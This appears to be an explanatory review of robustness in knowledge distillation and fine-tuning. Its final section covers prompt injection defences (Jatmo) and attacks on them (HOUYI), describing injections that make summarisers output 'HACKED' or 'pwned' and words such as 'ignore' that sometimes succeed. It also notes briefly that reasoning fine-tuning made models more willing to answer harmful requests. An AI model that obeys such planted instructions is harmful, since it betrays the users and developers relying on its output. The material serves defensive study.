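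On ColorMNIST, the teacher had little robustness for the student to learn. Colour indicates the right answer for 80 to 90% of the training digits but only 10% of the test digits, so a network that uses only colour would score 10% on the test. The teacher scored 11.9%, which suggests that it relied almost entirely on colour, and training the student to imitate it did not encourage the student to use other features.

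### Incomplete imitation

Even when the teacher uses sound features, the student may not copy them. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a student learned to classify celebrities as male or female from photographs where every woman was young and blond and every man was older and not blond. A student that used only hair colour could match a good teacher perfectly on these photographs but would misclassify women with brown hair.

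The student and its teacher disagreed on 2,351 test images, and 96% of these showed combinations of sex, age and hair colour that were missing from the training data. Six of the eight combinations were missing, so the figure would be 75% if the groups were equally large and disagreements were spread evenly over them. In a similar test with waterbirds and landbirds, 94% of disagreements came from the two missing combinations of bird and background, compared with 50% under the same assumptions.

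Students often fail to match their teachers even when the test data resemble the training data. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a ResNet56 into another ResNet56 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The student had enough capacity to copy the teacher, but the two networks predicted the same class on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added artificial training images.

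High agreement can also be misleading, because a teacher and a student that are each right on 95% of familiar images must agree on at least 90%, whatever cues they use. To test for this, Stanton and colleagues compared a teacher with its own students and with those of a second, independently trained teacher. The second teacher's students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so much of the agreement came from both networks being right.

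Stanton and colleagues tested two explanations for why students imitate their teachers poorly. The first is that the distillation data contain too few inputs to distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one. Varying the training images helped only modestly, and the best method reached 86% agreement with a teacher made of five networks.

The second explanation is that training doesn't find the right weights. To test this, they distilled a ResNet20 into an identical network. It agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 epochs, and on 83% after 5,000. The teacher's weights $\theta_T$ would have matched perfectly, so they tried starting the student partway towards them:

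$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\theta_{\text{random}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or less, training converged to a student that still disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 0.375, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A student that closely matches the teacher therefore existed, but training from random weights failed to find it.

More varied training data define the teacher's behaviour better but are harder for the student to fit. When Stanton and colleagues combined rotations, flips and colour changes, agreement between a teacher and student with the same architecture fell to 60% on the training images. Agreement on test images was still higher than with some methods that fitted their training images better.

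Closer imitation doesn't always make a student more accurate. When teacher and student had the same design, the student could beat its teacher, but it became less accurate as it copied the teacher more closely. With a stronger teacher made of three networks, closer imitation slightly improved accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that language models' agreement with their teachers correlated only weakly with their performance.

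### Using paraphrases to weight the teacher

Kannangara and Dutta suggest that distilled language models fail on shifted data because the student learns spurious cues in the distillation data and copies the teacher equally on every example, including those where the teacher relies on such cues. They report that students fall further behind their teachers on shifted data than on familiar data, but give no scores for the teachers, so the size of this effect is unclear.

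Their method, invariance-weighted distillation, addresses both causes:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, writes several versions of each training example. They change features such as style, sentence structure and vocabulary but keep the correct answer. One version of "The film was absolutely wonderful" says that the film was not disappointing at all.
2. The teacher answers all $K$ versions, including the original. Its disagreement $D$ is the average distance between its answers over all pairs of versions:

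$$D = \binom{K}{2}^{-1} \sum_{u<v} d\big(\hat{y}^{(u)}, \hat{y}^{(v)}\big)$$

3. The example gets a weight of $w = \exp(-D/t)$, where the temperature $t$ controls how strongly disagreement reduces the weight. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 in each training batch.
4. The student trains on all versions. The weight multiplies only the term for matching the teacher, and the term for the correct labels stays the same.

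Suppose the teacher answers three versions of each of two questions. For the first question, the distances between its answers are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so $D = 0.1$. For the second, they are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, so $D = 0.8$. At $t = 1$, the weights are 0.90 and 0.45, or 1.34 and 0.66 after rescaling in a batch of two. The student still learns from the teacher's inconsistent answers, but about half as much as from the consistent ones. At $t = 0.1$, the first weight is about 1,100 times the second, so the student learns almost nothing from the teacher's answers to the second question.

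Kannangara and Dutta distilled students from two families of language models, DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5. The table shows their results for MNLI and question answering. The question-answering students trained on SQuAD-v2, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages. SNLI has the same task as MNLI but uses image captions. NewsQA uses news articles, and Natural Questions uses real Google searches. The question-answering scores are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. In the middle column, the student trained on the paraphrases with equal weights.

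| Student and test | Standard distillation | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, MNLI (familiar) | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| DeBERTa, HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| DeBERTa, SNLI | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| DeBERTa, SQuAD-v2 (familiar) | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| DeBERTa, NewsQA | 39.5 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| DeBERTa, Natural Questions | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, MNLI (familiar) | 81.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
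| Qwen, HANS | 51.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen, SNLI | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, SQuAD-v2 (familiar) | 75.5 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen, NewsQA | 16.4 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 40.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

The weighted method had the best score in 15 of 16 shifted tests across four tasks. It beat standard distillation by an average of 4.3 points on HANS and SNLI and 14.9 points on the two question-answering tests. Most of this came from the paraphrases, which alone gained 2.6 and 14.5 points. The gains were mostly small on the other two tasks, recognising names and judging whether reviews are positive. After standard distillation, the DeBERTa student had little to regain on Yelp's business reviews, where it scored 91.4%, compared with 92.7% on familiar film reviews. The Qwen student had dropped much further, from 93.5% to 84.7%, but it scored slightly lower with the weighted method,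 at 83.6%.

Weighting may matter more at a lower temperature. In a smaller question-answering experiment with 5,000 training examples, the score on Natural Questions was 45.3 at $t = 0.1$ and 35.5 at $t = 30$, where the weights are almost equal. For classification, the usual distance can't exceed about 0.69, so at $t = 1$ no weight falls below 0.5 before rescaling. This limits how much the method can discount a teacher whose answers keep changing.

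The large drop on SQuAD-v2 makes the question-answering gains hard to interpret. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the original distribution. The students may instead have learned to answer too often. SQuAD-v2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so this habit would lower the score there, but it could raise scores on tests where most questions have answers. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would help distinguish these explanations.

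A teacher can also give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of an example. If it relies on a shortcut that survives every paraphrase, its answers barely change and the example gets a high weight. Kannangara and Dutta prove that weighting reduces the influence of spurious cues on the student's training relative to that of sound features, but they assume that the teacher's spurious errors average to zero across the versions of an example. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a bias that all the versions share.

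### Vision-language and reasoning models

Distillation on one dataset can also reduce robustness that the student already had. *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025) started with a small version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, and distilled a larger CLIP into it on ImageNet. The student's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 78.7% on ImageNet and from 60.8% to 70.1% on new photographs collected in a similar way. But it fell from 74.0% to 70.9% on renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and from 47.0% to 41.1% on ImageNet-A, the set of unusually difficult photographs.

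Training a student to match the teacher's internal activations as well as its outputs has unpredictable effects on accuracy on shifted data. *Recursive CLIP* (2026) found that adding activation matching to distillation gave one student its best accuracy on renditions, 47.5%. A student that reused the same layers several times reached only 17.0%, compared with 33.2% for the full combination of methods. Each result came from a single training run. On PACS, Zhang and colleagues found that matching an early layer lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 75.7%, while matching the last one raised it to 82.1%. Matching early layers may teach the student details of the training images that don't help on other kinds of images.

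Distilled reasoning models often learn from solutions written out by a stronger model, the teacher. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) notes that these solutions often cover only part of what the teacher might write. *Probing to Refine* (2026) describes distilled models that can solve 5 − 2 = 3 but often fail on the reverse, 3 + 2 = 5, and proposes training them on questions that test whether they understand a solution.

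Some distilled reasoning models may resemble their teacher less than they did before distillation. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how difficulty varied across problems for people, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from it. The distilled models' difficulty patterns had a correlation of 0.32 with DeepSeek-R1's, down from 0.39 before distillation. That difference could be due to chance, and it doesn't directly measure accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

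### Broader distillation data

If students fail because the distillation data leave too much of their behaviour undetermined, broader data should help. The clearest success is a small experiment by Stanton and colleagues, whose teacher was trained on only 200 MNIST digits. They trained a student of the same design on the teacher's outputs for a much larger set of handwritten characters, and it agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. Kannangara and Dutta's student models also improved with more examples. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the DeBERTa student's accuracy by 4 points on MNLI and by 16 on HANS.

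The choice of extra training data can matter as much as the amount. Popp and colleagues use an image generator to alter training photographs until the teacher assigns high confidence to the right class and the student does not. For the student that relied on hair colour, the generator could produce an older woman with dark hair. Training on such images gave higher accuracy on the worst-performing group in three datasets than training on images generated in other ways. The method relies on a teacher that doesn't share the student's shortcut.

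*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics by having the teacher write corrections for the kinds of mistakes the student makes. On two language models, this gave the best average accuracy over two familiar and three shifted tests. The training data excludes problems the teacher can't solve, so the student gets no help with them.

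When the distillation data are broad, distillation may improve performance on shifted data more than on familiar data. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied distillation during pretraining, when a language model first learns from a large general body of text. Distillation improved perplexity by up to 8.9% on text from other sources and by up to 4.3% on text like the training data. With one small teacher, perplexity got 0.3% worse on familiar text but improved by 1.6% on other text. These figures measure the benefit of having a teacher, so the student could still be much less robust than its teacher.

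## Why can fine-tuning for one task hurt accuracy on unfamiliar inputs?

Fine-tuning removes none of a network's weights, but it can still make the network much less accurate on inputs that the task data don't cover. One reason is that training changes the network's features mainly for the kinds of input it trains on, so a single output layer no longer suits both those inputs and others. The drop in accuracy varies greatly with the original model, the task data and the training settings, and fine-tuning sometimes improves accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

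### How training distorts features

A classifier's output layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. A developer who fine-tunes a general network for new classes usually has to replace this layer, and the new one starts with random weights or zeros. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that this starting point leads to the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. While the new layer's weights are still far from the right values, its errors also change the features.

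A model with two inputs and one feature is enough to show the effect:

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

Suppose the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$. The original training has produced a perfect feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the new output weight $v$ starts at 0. In every fine-tuning example, $x_2 = 0$.

If we train only $v$, it rises to 1 and the model is right on every input. If we train all three weights on the squared error in very small steps (gradient flow), they change as follows, where $c$ is a positive constant:

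$$\frac{dv}{dt} = c\,(1 - v b_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = c\,(1 - v b_1)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

The weight $b_2$ never changes, because its input is zero throughout training. Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow equally fast and $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of −1. Training stops when $v b_1 = 1$. These two conditions give $v = 0.786$ and $b_1 = 1.272$.

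The model now fits the training data perfectly, but on the input $(0, 1)$ it outputs 0.786 instead of 1. Because $b_1$ grew, the model could fit the training data without $v$ reaching 1, and $b_2$ did not grow to make up the difference. Stopping early would not help, since $v$ rises steadily from 0 to 0.786 and is closest to 1 at the end. If $v$ starts at 2 instead, training ends at $v = 1.82$, and the output on $(0, 1)$ is too large.

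Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two linear layers and many features. As the original features approach perfect ones,

$$\frac{L_{\text{OOD}}(\text{output layer alone})}{L_{\text{OOD}}(\text{full fine-tuning})} \to 0$$

where $L_{\text{OOD}}$ is the mean squared error on shifted data. The result holds at every moment of full fine-tuning, so stopping at the best moment can't rescue it. It has these main conditions:

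- The original features are good, so an output layer on top of them could give nearly the right answer on both familiar and shifted inputs.
- The shift is large, meaning that the new inputs vary in directions that are absent from the training data.
- The output layer starts at zero or at random values.
- The directions in the training data are neither perfectly aligned with the features nor at right angles to them, which is almost always true in practice.

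The theory predicts that full fine-tuning fits familiar data better than training only the output layer. If the original features are slightly wrong, no output layer can fit the task exactly, but full fine-tuning can correct the features.

This suggests training the output layer first and then the whole network. In the example, $v$ reaches 1 in the first stage, so no error remains and the second stage changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the original features are perfect, although training the output layer alone would then be enough. For imperfect features, they have only experimental evidence.

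### Results on ten shifts

They then tested the three procedures on deep image classifiers. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy on familiar data followed by accuracy on shifted data. The averages cover six familiar test sets and ten shifted ones.

| Training data → shifted data | Full fine-tuning | Output layer alone | Output layer, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
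| Living-17: some kinds of bear and other animals → different kinds | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| Satellite images: North America → Africa and Europe | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL, a similar dataset from another source | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close copy | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| Average | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

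Training only the output layer gave higher accuracy than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and a close copy of ImageNet, where the shift is small. Most of the 7-point average advantage came from three test sets with gaps of 18 to 24 points: DomainNet, ImageNet renditions such as paintings, and the unusually difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. The average advantage on the other seven was about 1.2 points.

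On DomainNet, full fine-tuning was also less accurate on familiar sketches, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images. Some of its 24-point deficit on shifted images may therefore come from having too little data to train so many weights.

Further tests support the theory. When Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, the accuracy of full fine-tuning rose to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% from training only the output layer. When the original network had worse features, full fine-tuning was more accurate on Living-17 for both familiar data (96% against 92%) and shifted data (71% against 66%).

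They also measured how far the features moved during training on Living-17. In full fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The features for familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but those for shifted images still moved almost 90% as far. In the two-input example, the feature for $(0, 1)$ doesn't move at all. Real images from different sources share many directions, so the simple model exaggerates the difference in how far training moves their features. Training the output layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

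### Effective robustness

Fine-tuning can also use up a model's advantage on shifted data without lowering its accuracy there. Among models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicts accuracy on many shifted versions quite closely. Effective robustness is the accuracy beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

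where $\beta$ is the trend fitted to models trained only on the familiar data. Suppose such models typically get 40% of sketches right if they score 75% on photographs, and 52% if they score 85%. A general model that scores 75% on photographs and 55% on sketches has an effective robustness of 15 points. If fine-tuning raises its score on photographs to 85% and leaves its score on sketches unchanged, only 3 points remain.

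*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) tracked models during fine-tuning on ImageNet. Pretrained models had effective robustness partway through, but it shrank as training continued and was gone by the end. Networks trained from random weights had none at any point in training.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

If the original is better on shifted data and the fine-tuned network on familiar data, a developer might want to combine them. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, do this by averaging their weights:

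$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The method, WiSE-FT, requires no extra training, and the result is no larger or slower than either network. However, the original network must already be able to perform the task. CLIP can because it matches images with text, so its encoding of a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" can serve as the output weights for the class "lemon". The table shows results for a large CLIP model on ImageNet and the average over five shifted versions of ImageNet.

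| Model | ImageNet | Shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Output layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Equal average of the original and the fully fine-tuned model | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model was more accurate than either of the two models it combined, on both kinds of data. Choosing the best $\alpha$ for the shifted data raised accuracy there only to 77.4%, so 0.5 was nearly optimal. On six further shifts, including wildlife photographs and satellite images, averaging improved accuracy over full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points and reduced accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.3 points.

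When only the output layer differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' logits. Suppose that, for a sketch of a lemon, the original model's logits are 6 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", while the fine-tuned model's are 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 for "lemon" and 3 for "orange", so the combined model classifies the sketch correctly. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tended to have the larger margin between its top two classes on shifted data, while the fine-tuned model tended to have the larger margin on ImageNet. The more confident model has more influence on the average, and it was usually also the more accurate one.

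This explanation doesn't fully apply to averaging every layer. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually produces a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging seems to work here because the fine-tuned network started from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. It is still an open question why averaging also improves accuracy on shifted data.

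Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who tests only on familiar data couldn't tell which learning rate would do better on shifted data.

An alternative is to penalise distance from the original weights during training. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests, WiSE-FT did at least as well as this method, and *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) argues that such penalties don't achieve satisfactory accuracy on familiar and shifted data at the same time. Weight averaging has also worked outside image classification. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that it helped robot controllers generalise on a new task and keep their earlier skills, and that averaging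 only the language-model weights was often enough.

### Losses despite a good output layer

A badly initialised output layer can't explain every loss of accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's own output layer, and full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on shifted data by 4.8 points. That layer was reasonable but not ideal for ImageNet, since training it alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points. Feature distortion may therefore still have contributed to the loss.

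Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. They took vision transformers whose output layer was already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned each on one of eight ImageNet variants, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested it on the other seven. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three models with the same architecture but different original training data.

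| Method | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Full ImageNet, 14 million images | LAION-2B, 2 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| Output layer alone | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Output layer, then everything | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |

The LAION-2B model was the most robust before fine-tuning and among the least robust afterwards. Training the output layer first barely helped it, and averaging recovered less than half of the lost robustness. Both methods worked much better for the other two models.

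However, much of this collapse depended on the training settings. With a different optimiser (AdamW) and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points after full fine-tuning, so a 38-point loss is avoidable. That model and one trained on OpenAI's 400 million images were still the least robust of those compared.

Hwang and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images fell further when they fine-tuned it on fewer ImageNet photographs per class. The LAION-2B model had last trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, yet fine-tuning it on 50,000 photographs of the same kind reduced its accuracy on renditions from 68.8% to 36.3%.

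Fine-tuning on a narrower task can reduce accuracy even more. After a smaller CLIP model trained on LAION-2B was fine-tuned on photographs of 196 types of car, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 66.6% to 6.8%. The accuracy of a model with the same design but only 100 million original training images fell from 52.5% to 43.9%. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the size of the original dataset explains the difference, but they can't fully account for it.

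### When the task needs a new feature

Training the output layer first can also fail if the original network lacks a feature the task requires. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a task that requires several features the network already has and one it lacks. If only the output layer trains, the weights on the existing features shift to compensate for the missing one. The second stage then starts with the wrong weights, which can still distort the existing features.

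Their alternative is to train both layers together but let the output layer learn much faster. In the two-input example, if $v$ learns ten times as fast as the other weights, $v^2/10 - b_1^2$ stays constant, and training ends at $v = 0.957$ instead of 0.786. Boursier and Flammarion analyse the limit in which the output layer adapts instantly and the unit that will learn the new feature starts with tiny weights. The old features then stay fixed while this unit learns the new one. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs and doesn't depend on how many features the network already has.

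The proof assumes that the original training found the old features exactly and that all features are at right angles to each other. The advantage may not hold in practice, since Kumar and colleagues got better results on Living-17 by training the output layer first than by giving it a higher learning rate.

### Image models that improve

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite of Kumar and colleagues' result on DomainNet. They took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images, fine-tuned it on one visual style at a time and tested it on the others. Training only the output layer gave the lowest average accuracy on unfamiliar styles (61%), and full fine-tuning gave the highest (73%). Five methods that train small parts of the network or small additions to it also did better than training only the output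 layer.

The results may disagree because a network trained mostly on ordinary photographs represents sketches and diagrams poorly, so fine-tuning can improve its features. The figures are also each method's best accuracy on unfamiliar styles during training, and a developer without data in those styles wouldn't know when to stop. But this probably doesn't account for a 12-point gap, because that accuracy mostly levelled off and fell only slightly later.

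Li and colleagues also tested the network's resistance to attack throughout fine-tuning on a set of everyday objects, using PGD attacks limited to changes of 1/255. For several methods, including full fine-tuning, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 training steps, then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. The same fine-tuning procedure can therefore preserve accuracy on new kinds of image while making the network easier to fool.

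Fine-tuning can also target a known shift. Models that analyse tissue samples often respond to differences between scanners and stains, which have nothing to do with disease. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a short round of fine-tuning without labels made such models less sensitive to these differences and generally better at medical tasks, though a few got slightly worse on some tests. The paper measured robustness by how strongly biological features outweigh irrelevant ones inside the network, which is a less direct measure than accuracy on images from a new hospital.

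### Language models trained on one subject

Training a language model on one subject can improve its performance on others. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model with no earlier instruction training, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They then tested it on programming, graduate-level science and a broad exam.

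| Fine-tuning data | Programming | Science | Broad exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Checked solutions with long reasoning | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 |
| Long reasoning about a number game | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 |

Even training on a simple number game improved the model's programming, so it apparently learned general habits from the long solutions, such as checking its work and backtracking. This is a different kind of test from sketches and photographs. The original model had probably seen plenty of code and science, so fine-tuning may mainly have taught it to use what it already knew. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions without the useful habits. The training also made models more willing to answer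 harmful requests.

Short training runs can be misleading. Performance on several other subjects first fell below the original model's and then rose above it, so a test after one pass through the data would have missed most of the benefit. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a programming score of 51.7, compared with 45.4 for one pass through 20,000 examples.

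*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found nearly the reverse, with performance on shifted tasks peaking early in ordinary fine-tuning and then declining. Long solutions take longer to learn, which may explain the later gains in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Nobody can yet predict when a given model will perform best, so a developer would have to test on unfamiliar tasks throughout training.

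Several studies have asked whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, avoids the problem. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) tested models on a variant of a card game in which players combine numbers to make 24. After ordinary fine-tuning reduced performance on the variant, reinforcement learning raised it from 9.0% to 15.4% for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and from 17.1% to 19.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning could not restore performance after severe overfitting. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks if the training data are suitable. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that data quality has a large effect.

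## Does restricting a language model to one task protect it from hostile prompts?

Restricting a language model to one task can make it much harder to hijack with hidden instructions, but the benefit depends on how the developer restricts it. A model that never learned to follow instructions ignores most of the ones an attacker plants in its input. A general model told to stick to one task often answers other requests if the user disguises them. Small models trained to detect attacks can miss most attacks of a kind they weren't trained on.

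### A model that never learned to follow instructions

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model. They usually then train it on instructions and suitable responses (instruction tuning) so that it does what people ask. In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) attribute prompt injection to two causes: the model receives the developer's instruction and the data as one piece of text, and instruction tuning teaches it to follow instructions anywhere in that text.

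Suppose a shop uses a model to summarise customer reviews, and one "review" contains an instruction to stop summarising and print a certain word. An instruction-tuned model may well comply, whereas a base model fine-tuned only to summarise reviews should treat the instruction as part of the review.

An ordinary application joins its prompt $P$ to the data $D$ and sends both to a general model $M$, which returns $M(P + D)$. Jatmo replaces $M$ with a model $F$ that does only this task and receives only $D$. The developer makes $F$ in three steps:

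1. Collect harmless inputs $D_i$, such as sets of reviews.
2. Have an instruction-tuned teacher produce the outputs, $R_i = M(P + D_i)$.
3. Fine-tune a base model on the pairs $(D_i, R_i)$, without the prompt.

The teacher is vulnerable to prompt injection, but it only processes inputs that no attacker controls. A developer who has no inputs can have GPT-4 write ten, then many more modelled on those ten, and put them all in the same format. Jatmo models reached 96% of the teacher's quality with one real example as a guide and 800 synthetic ones for training.

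For the main tests, Piet and colleagues trained davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, on up to 400 real inputs per task, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher. They attacked each model with 13 injections, ten from a prompt-hacking competition and three written for the task. They tried each injection at the start, middle and end of the data, and counted an attack as successful only if the whole reply was "HACKED". The table gives the success rate of the most successful injection at each position, and Jatmo's highest rate across positions.

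| Task | GPT-3.5-Turbo, start | Middle | End | Jatmo, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing computer code | 98% | 12% | 96% | 0% |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 89% | 99% | 0% |
| Summarising product reviews | 98% | 93% | 100% | 2% |
| Translating English into French | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| Summarising news | 99% | 71% | 100% | 1% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 89% | 84% | 85% | 0% |
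| Rating how similar two sentences are | 99% | – | 100% | 0% |

Piet and colleagues report that two of 23,400 attempted attacks on Jatmo succeeded, although their table implies at least one more. Jatmo's output quality was within 2% of the teacher's on every task. GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the outputs on four tasks and may have favoured models trained to imitate it.

The ten competition injections were those that worked best on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The test therefore mainly shows that attacks on a general model don't transfer to Jatmo, and an attacker who searched for weaknesses in a Jatmo model might do better. The strict definition of success probably missed few partial successes, since a manual check of 3,900 attacked news summaries found only four.

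Jatmo can't protect a model from false data. Someone who posts invented complaints can still make a summary negative without giving the model any instructions. Piet and colleagues also say that Jatmo isn't meant to stop jailbreaks or adversarial examples. Each prompt needs its own model, which makes the method impractical for chatbots.

### Stronger attacks on Jatmo

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested the method with newer base models and a more systematic attack. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and two sizes of Qwen1.5 on 1,500 examples, each containing three beauty-product reviews and a summary by GPT-3.5. They also fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the same data.

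The attack framework, HOUYI, builds each injection from an ordinary-looking task, a separator such as a line break, and the malicious instruction. It then varies and recombines these parts to find versions that work. One set of 72 injections contained an instruction to add "pwned" to the model's output, and another set of 72 contained an instruction to reveal the date. The quality score, ROUGE-L, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary.

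| Model | Quality | "pwned" | Date | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.29 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.33 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 0.43 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The GPT-3.5-Turbo result supports Piet and colleagues' prediction that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on one task wouldn't stop prompt injection. In this test, the protection came from starting with a base model, and training on one task added none by itself. This limits who can use Jatmo, because providers tend to offer only instruction-tuned models, as Piet and colleagues complained.

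The base models still followed some instructions, so the premise that a base model can't follow them is only partly true. Injections containing words such as "append" and "ignore" sometimes worked, as did injections in other languages. Words such as "python" and "script" could make a model write irrelevant code instead of a summary. Suri and McCrae suggest that base models learn this behaviour from tutorials and programming forums in their original training data.

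The higher success rates don't come only from a stronger attack, because adding a word to the end of a summary is easier than replacing the whole reply, and the models were different. The date test may also have counted some innocent outputs as successes, because it looked for anything in date format. However, Suri and McCrae replaced HOUYI's automatic rewriting with variants they prepared using ChatGPT, so a full search against each model might have found more weaknesses.

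They also conclude that models that write better summaries are easier to hijack. The evidence for this trade-off is weak. The two worst summarisers differ by only two successful attacks out of 144, so among the Jatmo models the trend depends almost entirely on the larger Qwen1.5. GPT-3.5-Turbo adds little evidence because it is instruction-tuned and GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries. In the original tests, Jatmo models came close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality while resisting nearly every attack.

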